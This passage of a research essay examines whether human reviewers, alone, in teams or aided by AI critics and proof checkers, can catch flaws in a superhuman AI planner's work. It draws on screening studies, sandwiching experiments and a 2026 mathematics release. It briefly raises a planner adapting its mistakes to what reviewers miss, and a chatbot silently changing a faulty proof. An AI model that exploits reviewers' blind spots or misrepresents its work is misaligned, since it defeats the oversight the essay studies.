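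Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons of rare and more common targets from 29 publications. In most of them, the rare targets appeared on 2% to 5% of trials. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Reluctance increased about as much among professionals as among novices. The increase was larger in small studies, so the average may be inflated, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

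A change in reluctance alone does not fit the hospital figures very well. Pooled across readers, *d′* was about 1.8 in the lab session and 1.4 at work. If *d′* had stayed at 1.8 while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, the miss rate would have risen from 12% to only about 17%, which accounts for 5 of the 18 percentage points in the actual rise to 30%. Reluctance alone would explain the whole rise if the true false alarm rate at work was 10%, but ten false alarms among 50 healthy cases are only barely compatible with that rate. Some of the increase may therefore come from other features of ordinary work, so it would be rash to attribute all of it to rarity.

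In the pooled studies, people also shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Some researchers saw no shift in tasks such as spotting road hazards when people got no feedback. In sorting tasks without feedback, people have even shifted the other way, counting milder cases as examples of the thing that had become rare. Caruso and colleagues conclude that lab studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom hear how they did.

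Plan reviewers would probably be in that position, so they would not necessarily become too lenient. A reviewer who had gone a year without finding a serious flaw might start objecting to trivial ones. But a planner's good reputation could have the same effect as feedback by leading reviewers to expect few flaws, and they would still have to decide when to stop looking. Flaws were common in all the studies of AI work described earlier, and for that reason their miss rates are more likely to be too low than too high for a planner that is nearly always right.

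The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Searchers found more of the rare targets in only one attempt, which interrupted the search with short bursts of frequent targets and gave feedback during them. That attempt also increased false alarms.

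### Lab and field across psychology

*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) covers a much broader range of tasks than mammography and baggage screening. It draws on 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to compare 217 pairs of lab and field results, each pair on the same question. It repeats an earlier study, *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Craig Anderson and colleagues, 1999), which examined 38 topics and concluded that lab findings generally hold outside the lab.

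Mitchell's correlation between lab and field results was 0.71. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that it was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology. *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the field result had the opposite sign to the lab result in 30 of the 217 pairs, or about one in seven. Coppock and Green (2015) found a similar rank correlation, 0.73, when they reanalysed social science experiments run both in the lab and in the field. They warn that how researchers choose pairs and which results get published may distort this correlation.

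A correlation of 0.71 means that questions with larger effects in the lab tend to have larger effects in the field, and that lab results account for about half of the variation in field results. It doesn't mean that the effects are the same size, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every field effect were exactly half the lab effect. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 pairs of lab and field effects from research on work, and the average effect was 0.25 in the lab and 0.14 in the field.

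The figure also applies only to effects, such as the difference a training course makes, and not to the miss rate itself. Each of Mitchell's pairs compares an average over several lab studies with an average over several field studies, so a single experiment with 12 or 36 participants would match field results less closely.

The correlation gives some support to the modest forecast described earlier, that a change which helps in the lab will also help at work. The support is strongest for large effects, which Mitchell found more likely to hold up than medium or small ones. He suggests that organisational psychologists' lab results carry over well because they try to bring the workplace into the lab, whereas social psychologists more often try to evoke the right feeling with different materials. By that reasoning, experiments where people review realistic plans should carry over better than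 experiments with puzzles. But Jarrett notes that studies of performance evaluation carried over less well than other topics in organisational psychology, and judging someone's performance is probably closer to reviewing a plan than most of those topics. Mitchell advises assessing external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting", and nobody has a field result for superhuman planners to compare with lab results.

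### What plan reviewers would lack

The task in breast screening changes little over time. Soh's readers could reread images up to five years old because they were still looking for the same disease in the same kind of image. Reviewers of a planner would face new kinds of plan, and probably new kinds of mistake, with each generation of models, so a test that ranked them well one year might not do so the next.

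Unlike tumours, a planner trained to win approval could also, in effect, adapt to the people checking it, since training would favour whatever mistakes they fail to notice. In real baggage screening, smugglers try to avoid detection too. *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 40% or more for untrained people searching for rare targets in the lab. The screeners' figure is extreme and the gap may have several causes, but the gap is a reason not to rely on lab tasks in which nobody is trying to hide the target.

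Most importantly, the people who run screening programmes eventually find out who had cancer, though slowly. Soh and colleagues put the incidence at about seven cancers per 1,000 women, so someone who reads 2,000 examinations a year would see only about 14 cancers in that time, and measuring one reader's miss rate can take years. For some healthy cases, the researchers had to rely on two readers agreeing. Evans and colleagues could measure the gap between the 12% and 30% miss rates because biopsies and years of follow-up had shown which cases were cancers. Without a similar way to establish which plans were flawed, an organisation could not work out how far to adjust a lab miss rate.

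## Can novices reviewing today's AI stand in for experts reviewing a superhuman planner?

Researchers don't have a superhuman planner to test, but they can easily find people who know less than today's models. A layperson checking an AI system's answer about contract law is in some ways in the same position as an expert reviewing a superhuman planner's work. If how well reviewers catch errors depends on how far the maker of the work is ahead of them, researchers could use cheap experiments with novices to predict how experts will do later.

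Using novices who review today's AI as stand-ins for experts who review a superhuman planner assumes that the share of flaws a reviewer misses depends only on how far the AI's ability exceeds the reviewer's. A novice with an ability of 20 reviewing a model at 50 would then miss the same share of flaws as an expert at 80 reviewing a planner at 110. The assumption fails if experts know things that help them find flaws even in work they could not have done, since the miss rate would then also depend on the reviewer's own ability. It also fails if a single number is too crude a measure of ability.

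### How a sandwiching experiment works

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design based on this argument. She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who oversee it and that of the experts who score the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

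Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They may question it, train it or have copies of it argue with each other, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then assess the result by comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers change the oversight method and start again, to find one that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, since nobody could correct the overseers of a superhuman system afterwards.

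### An early success and a simpler explanation

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
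|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts (exam) or readers without a time limit (story) | 90% | 94% |

In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people using an unreliable assistant scored higher than both the assistant alone and themselves unaided. But this result comes from only four people per task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for outscoring the model unaided. This kept the participants weaker than the model, as the sandwiching design requires, but removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

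Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found little sign in the exam-question transcripts that cross-examining the model had helped participants, though the participants thought it had. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives figures of 3.6 and 5.8 for a replication by Bowman's group. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, since people presumably also talk longer about harder questions.

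Some rough arithmetic shows how much that strategy could achieve. Suppose participants know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest from four options. Their unaided score of 57% then implies that *k* is about 43%. If they give the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right with probability *g*, together they score

*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

The model got 57% of the exam questions right when asked directly, so the formula gives about 76%, close to the actual score of 75%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably does worse on the questions people don't know, and better prompting raised its score to 66%. Still, a person and a model can in principle beat their separate scores by almost 20 points without the person catching any of the model's mistakes.

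Under the same assumptions, the advantage over the model alone is *k*(1 − *g*). If *k* is 43%, the advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only two points when it is right 95% of the time. There is no advantage when people know nothing that the model doesn't. Reviewers of a superhuman planner might have little to add beyond local facts that the planner lacked.

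The story questions are better evidence of real checking. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions, and the formula predicts 72% accuracy, below the actual 77%. Some of Bowman's participants asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story. This works well when the reviewer has the text, but a forecast of how a factory will run in ten years is much harder to check this way.

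### Chatting with a model that is usually right

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They selected the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and gave them the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended.

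Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted with the model and revised their probabilities. They spent about seven minutes per question. Half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before chatting.

Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after the conversation. The 71% was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

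The published totals also give a rough estimate of the detection rate. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.6, similar to that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study. Wrong answers made up 25% of all the model's answers and about 20% of those that participants accepted, so their review reduced the risk only slightly.

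The 38% overstates how often participants caught the model's errors themselves. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant made a lucky mistake, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

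Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, they didn't improve significantly more than the other group. Their probabilities were also less well calibrated, because the other group deferred to the model more and the model was usually right. Deferring to a model can therefore improve a calibration score, and would improve it even more if the model made fewer errors.

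Half the participants in the experiment knew they could earn a £6 bonus. This incentive made no detectable difference, but the bonus did not depend on answering correctly. Participants would earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning improved its accuracy on new questions by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus, though imitating one participant's long conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

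### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Seven minutes with no outside sources is a weak test of what people can do, so Recchia and colleagues made the conditions in their main experiment more favourable. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions in similar fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then researched online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

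GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The freelancers averaged about 35.5 without the research questions and 35 with them, but the difference was not significant. So on average, they introduced at least as many errors as they corrected. In the first wave of recruits, those with the research questions did slightly worse than the others. This gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and relaxed some of the instructions.

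The freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose again after their research, even when the answers were wrong. It rose more for right answers, so the research helped somewhat. Several wrote that they trusted an answer more because they had found nothing against it. One had seen "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

Some of that is reasonable, because an unsuccessful search for mistakes is evidence that there are none. But it should not raise confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the reviewer starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the AI is right. If she finds nothing, the odds should rise by a factor of 0.95/0.70, to about 4 to 1. If she finds a contradiction, they should fall by a factor of six, to 1 to 2. Over all the wrong answers, the average change in the logarithm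 of the odds is

0.7 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ −0.32.

For someone who knows the percentages and updates accordingly, this average cannot be positive, whatever the percentages are. But the freelancers' average log-odds rose, so they probably read too much into fruitless searches or failed to recognise contradictions when they saw them. Some may also have waited to form a firm opinion until they had done the research. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

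The research questions may have failed because many of them were unhelpful. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, like the 106 freelancers in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the freelancers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer first may raise the scores of the weakest reviewers and lower those of the strongest. This is only a guess based on ten people whom the researchers had not assigned at random, but if true, it would matter to an organisation that wanted to use its best experts as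 reviewers.

### Would experts behave like these novices?

Recchia and colleagues argue that even highly trained judges may defer to a model that excels at many things, assuming it is also right about the matter in front of them. They also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better at the task than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone. These results fit the idea that people's ability relative to the AI matters, but they don't show that experts and novices behave alike when the AI is equally far ahead of them.

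Experts do have advantages over novices that could make the analogy fail, such as knowing which checks exist. A structural engineer who could not have designed a bridge may still know which load calculation to ask for. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most misses happened because nobody had run the test that would have revealed the error, and the freelancers seem to have had the same trouble choosing what to research. But the experts who rated GPT-4's suggestions were working on questions their field had already settled, and they too might not know what to check in a new kind of plan.

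Experts may also be better at noticing when they don't understand something. The freelancers had to state a probability even if they had understood little, and one felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A reviewer with the authority to reject a plan could withhold approval when she was confused. She would miss fewer flaws, but if the planner were superhuman, she might also reject most of its best work. She also might not notice her confusion, since Kaufman and Murali's programmers, most of them professionals, were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

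Finally, experts can ask for a simpler plan. The participants in these experiments had to judge whatever answer they got. Drexler's open agency would instead produce several plans, so an expert could choose one she could check, though it might be less effective. A novice could also ask for a simpler plan, but would find it harder to tell whether it left out something essential.

Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias they found may not carry over to settings where evaluation is easier, for instance because the judges are experts. It seems likely that the bias would not carry over to experts reviewing work within their competence, but this is less clear for experts who are as far behind the planner as the freelancers were behind GPT-4. Neither of their experiments tested that second case.

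Novices could therefore make human review look worse than it would be with experts. But sandwiching also makes review look better than it would be with a superhuman planner, because the miss rate includes only mistakes that an expert can recognise and leaves out flaws that no expert would see. The freelancers could also read web pages written by people who understood the subject. Strict sandwiching forbids this, and no such pages would exist for a planner's new ideas. Neither effect has been measured, so a novice's miss rate doesn't give an upper or lower bound on the miss rate of an expert reviewing a superhuman planner.

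Sandwiching experiments are more useful for testing whether a review procedure does better than trusting the model. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten just showing human judges the answer a frontier model favoured. Their tests covered two simple methods and questions with only two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. But an organisation would have reason to doubt any procedure that had never beaten that baseline with novices, because its experts might also defer to the model.

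### Asking for small decisions instead

Involving people before a plan exists is another way to make it easier to judge. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* with requirements documents for websites, which describe what a site should do before anyone builds it. The user starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The system divides the job into a tree of topics and asks the user to pick from or rank a few options for each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the system revises the rest of the tree to fit the answers so far, and at the end it writes the document.

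Zhou and colleagues built 37 test cases from real websites, each with a detailed list of what the user supposedly wanted. They scored each finished document by the share of those requirements it met. With GPT-5, the score rose from 0.50 after an ordinary conversation to 0.67 with the tree, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 0.57 to 0.62. The largest relative gain was 54%, from 0.36 to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Google's coding tool had scored 0.46 with no conversation, and the gain over that score was only 19%.

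The researchers present this as sandwiching, but in these tests one language model simulated the non-expert and another replaced the expert evaluator. The simulated user also answered from the full list of requirements, while real people often discover what they want as they go along. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to try the system on ten cases, and the documents matched the requirements better as that person answered more questions. That is encouraging, but one person is very little evidence about how well novices can steer a model.

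The score also measures whether a document reflects the user's wishes, but a plan can reflect them and still fail. Someone can choose between two payment pages without being able to tell whether either is secure. And if a plan depends on 50 choices and the user gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 will be right only about 36% of the time. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method could amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles on the wrong objective, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

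## Would more time, better tools and teams catch what a single reviewer misses?

Almost everyone who checked AI work in the experiments did so alone, usually for a few minutes per item. An organisation approving a factory plan could assign several experts, give them weeks and buy software to help them. The low detection rates might therefore reflect the experimental conditions more than any limit on human review. How much a team would gain depends largely on whether its members miss the same flaws.

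### What extra reviewers add

How much extra reviewers help depends on whether some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of flaws, and the organisation acts on any objection, so a flaw gets through only when every reviewer misses it. If all flaws are equally hard to see, three reviewers working independently catch 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. But if each reviewer catches 80% of one half of the flaws and nobody can see the other half, one reviewer still catches 40% overall, while three catch 99% of the visible half and none of the rest, which is just under 50% in total. Adding more reviewers cannot raise that total above 50%.

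The general rule for two reviewers is fairly simple. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their chances of catching a particular flaw, which vary from flaw to flaw. The share of flaws that both miss is

(1 − average *p*₁)(1 − average *p*₂) + Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The covariance at the end is positive if the two tend to find the same flaws easy to spot, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

| Two reviewers who each catch 40% | Covariance | Caught by at least one |
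|---|---|---|
| Both can see only the same half of the flaws | +0.16 | 48% |
| Both have the same chance with every flaw | 0 | 64% |
| Each can see only the half that the other can't | −0.16 | 80% |

A second reviewer with different knowledge can help far more than one with the same knowledge. All 12 raters in the EduPanel study accepted the video's mistake about DNA replication, and a 13th with the same background would probably have accepted it too. But a planner might produce arguments whose flaws no reviewer could find, and then even a varied team would do little better than a single reviewer.

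Other misses look more like bad luck or haste. Nearly half the cancers that radiologists missed at work in Evans's study were visible enough for all six lab readers to find, so a second reading would probably have caught several of them. In Dissanayake's programming tasks, 9 in 12 programmers working alone repaired the billing function, but only 1 in 12 repaired the class-times function. At those rates, the chance that at least one of three programmers working independently would make the repair is 98% for the billing function and 23% for the class-times function. Reaching 90% for the class-times function would take 27 programmers.

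Reviewers can't easily tell from their own results which situation they are in. A common way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare what two reviewers found, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If there are 100 flaws, the two reviewers in the top row of the table each find 40, and 32 of these are the same. The standard estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. The pair have found 48 different flaws, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 52 do.

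A team's performance also depends on how it combines verdicts. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of flaws and the majority decides, the team catches only 35%, fewer than one reviewer would alone. Rejecting a plan after any single objection avoids this but increases false alarms. If each reviewer rejects 10% of sound plans, three reject 27%. With the shared blind spots described above, the team would approve about 50% of flawed plans and 73% of sound ones. The odds that an approved plan is flawed would then be 0.69 times what they were before review, slightly worse than the 0.67 for a single reviewer. A team needs time to discuss objections and drop the mistaken ones. If it dropped all of those and kept every real one, the figure would fall to 0.50.

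Some of the evidence is discouraging, since neither working in pairs nor having extra time helped people find rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' image searches. But searching an image is a narrow task, and a team reviewing a long plan could divide it by expertise.

### A machine as the second reviewer

AI critics are a cheap way to add a reviewer that might have different blind spots. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, an early critic they built at OpenAI by training a model from the GPT-4 family to point out errors in code. To test it, they paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers. They also asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for CriticGPT.

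The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on an example, much longer than participants in most of the experiments described earlier. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. With another hour, reviewers might have written more, but they would not necessarily have learned an unfamiliar programming library.

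People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by reducing the number of invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they would probably not have caught a flaw that it had missed. An organisation that wants the benefit of two different reviewers might do better to have people record their own objections before they see the AI's.

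McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its comments agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without comments gave answers first rated flawless such a low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a convincing but mistaken comment could also have lowered a rating. Still, the 6% suggests that a second reviewer from the same pool, working without comments, would have changed few verdicts.

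These models are now old, and the code samples were short. The researchers did not study complex bugs spread across many lines, which are probably more like the flaws in a long plan.

### Reviewing instructions that no test can check

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines something closer to a plan, the instruction files that programmers increasingly keep alongside their code. These files contain instructions for AI coding agents on which commands to run, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone. Because the files are ordinary prose, no automatic test can show whether an instruction is true, complete or necessary. The researchers collected 2,870 proposed changes to such files from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

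People and AI reviewers both commented on the instruction file in 446 cases. AI had written or helped write the file in 139 of these, and in 109 of the 139 (78%) a person raised a substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. People also commented more often on missing content (about 25% of their comments, compared with 5% of the AI comments) and less often on structure or formatting (3%, compared with 19%).

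AI reviewers on GitHub may never have been asked to look for missing content, so Yang and colleagues also tested three of them directly. They gave Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code all the files as they stood at the time of each review. Each tool raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and the researchers had confirmed, and the three together raised 6.9%. In one case, an AI reviewer praised a file for getting the folder structure right, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

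These figures do not show that people are better reviewers overall. The benchmark consists of concerns that people raised, so an AI tool got no credit for finding a real flaw that every person had missed. The researchers also ran each tool only once, with its standard review command, and almost a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. Better instructions might raise the rates considerably. If people and AI are both finding real problems, the low overlap is useful for a team because each catches flaws that the other misses.

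Adding more AI reviewers seems to help less. On a benchmark of ordinary code that Yang and colleagues cite, single tools found 20% to 32% of known concerns and four tools together found 41.5%. Four independent tools would have found 59% together even if each had found only 20% alone.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

Research mathematics is perhaps the closest existing case of an institution reviewing work that most of its members could not have produced. A proof is in some respects easier to review than a plan, because the whole argument is on the page, its truth does not depend on future events, and mathematicians can take years to decide.

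On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, each largely the work of an unreleased model. By the next day it had withdrawn three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, though some of the changes only clarified statements or corrected a citation.

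Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI had missed the error in its checks before publication.

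The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is weak evidence of how many are wrong, because so few people had read them. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody can calculate what share of the flaws the reviewers have found without knowing how many there are.

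Some evidence suggests that a different kind of checker can find errors that earlier reviews missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision.

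In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician named Tang, and OSVerify found a major error that an AI review had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, and then OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again. The writer and the unsuccessful reviewers were all OpenAI products, so shared blind spots would explain the misses. Chance would also explain them, since three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would all miss a given error 22% of the time.

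### What a proof checker settles

Some of OpenAI's results have much stronger support than a reviewer's opinion. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the checker. Nobody has to follow the argument or trust its author, so a large capability gap does not matter for that part of the review.

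People still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what the paper claims, but the theorem is usually much shorter than the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a related analysis of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the computer-checked proof. But reviewers make mistakes with short statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. When they then asked AI models to look for mistranslations, the models found some in 11 of the 50.

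This result is very different from the one for instruction files. The AI reviewers here had a narrow question and a published theorem to check each translation against, whereas a reviewer of an instruction file often has to know what the project needs. An organisation might therefore get more from AI reviewers by asking whether a plan meets a specific written requirement than by asking whether it is good.

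A proof that Lean accepts also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A chatbot was given a bad proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is clearly wrong because it gives −1 rather than 1 at *x* = 0. When asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted this proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

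Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced this proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. One written lemma controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

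This may not matter much to an organisation that only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more if people intend to rely on the written explanation. A planner could likewise supply a correct calculation with a misleading account of why the plan works, and engineers who later had to adapt the plan would probably use that account.

People also have to judge whether a true theorem answers the question that was asked. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and presented it as part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the result is a weak kind of existence proof that the prize rules specifically exclude. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the problem requires.

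People would have to do more of this work themselves when checking plans. Given a list of jobs and how long each one takes, software could check that a factory's schedule never assigns one crane to two jobs at once. It could not check whether the list was complete or the times were realistic. Someone would also have to define "safe" formally before a program could prove that a plan was safe, and if that definition were wrong, the program could correctly prove that an unsafe plan met it. A proof checker therefore helps most when the flaw is a faulty step in an argument and least when it is a false assumption about the world.

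### When the plans arrive faster than people can read them

Even if teams and better tools help, institutions may still do badly because they will have too much to review and too little time. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, the average result in the mathematics release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes how the mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single AI proof. At that rate, the release's 372 problems would take about 31 person-years. Checking a proof may be quicker than rewriting it, but only a few specialists can check any given result.

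Poor writing makes a reviewer's job harder. According to Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, one mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown a poorly written manuscript on one of his favourite problems straight in the bin. That is a sensible policy for a journal, since whoever submits a proof is responsible for explaining it. An organisation could also reject poorly explained plans, although it would lose some good ones.

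Changes to instruction files show what can happen without such a policy. About 72% of those that Yang and colleagues studied received no substantive review. Most were part of a larger proposal, and for a third of all the changes, people or AI tools reviewed something else in the proposal, usually code, but never commented on the instructions. Reviewers could overlook a dangerous clause in a long plan in the same way. Detection rates from experiments would not reflect this, because experimenters make sure that every participant looks at the flawed item.

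When reviewers are limited, using teams can also mean catching fewer flaws overall. If an organisation has only enough reviewers for one review per plan, and each reviewer catches 40% of flaws, giving every plan one reviewer catches 40% overall. Giving a third of the plans three independent reviewers and leaving the rest unread catches 78% of the flaws in that third, but only 26% overall. Teams are better only if the organisation can pick out a third of its plans that accounts for more than 51% of the potential harm. With the shared blind spots described earlier, that third would have to account for more than 81%.

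For large projects this condition may be easy to meet. A company building one factory needs only one plan, and a mistake in it could cost more than mistakes in hundreds of routine decisions. The company can also wait for the review to finish before it starts building, unless a competitor or an emergency forces it to start sooner. OpenAI chose to release hundreds of manuscripts at once, but a buyer of plans doesn't have to accept them in such large batches. The objection about volume is much stronger when an AI system produces thousands of everyday plans and nobody has identified the dangerous ones in advance.

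In Drexler's open agency, AI critics would discard most plans before people saw them, so the people making the final decision could spend longer on each remaining plan. But the critics would have found no serious flaw in those plans, so human reviewers would add protection only to the extent that they could catch flaws the critics had missed.

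## Do real stakes and accountability make reviewers more careful?

Most participants in the experiments on AI work had little to lose if they missed an error. Someone who misses an error in a factory plan she approves could lose her job, and other people could lose much more. If that makes her more careful, lab miss rates overstate how often reviewers like her miss errors. The economist Richard Thaler summed up this common objection in 1986: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right."

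Researchers have offered people large bonuses and made them answer for their decisions to test whether this makes them more careful. Companies also have records of what people approve at work.

### A month's income for a right answer

For *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind with a bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus for each session at either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The larger sum, about $130, was more than the median student's monthly income.

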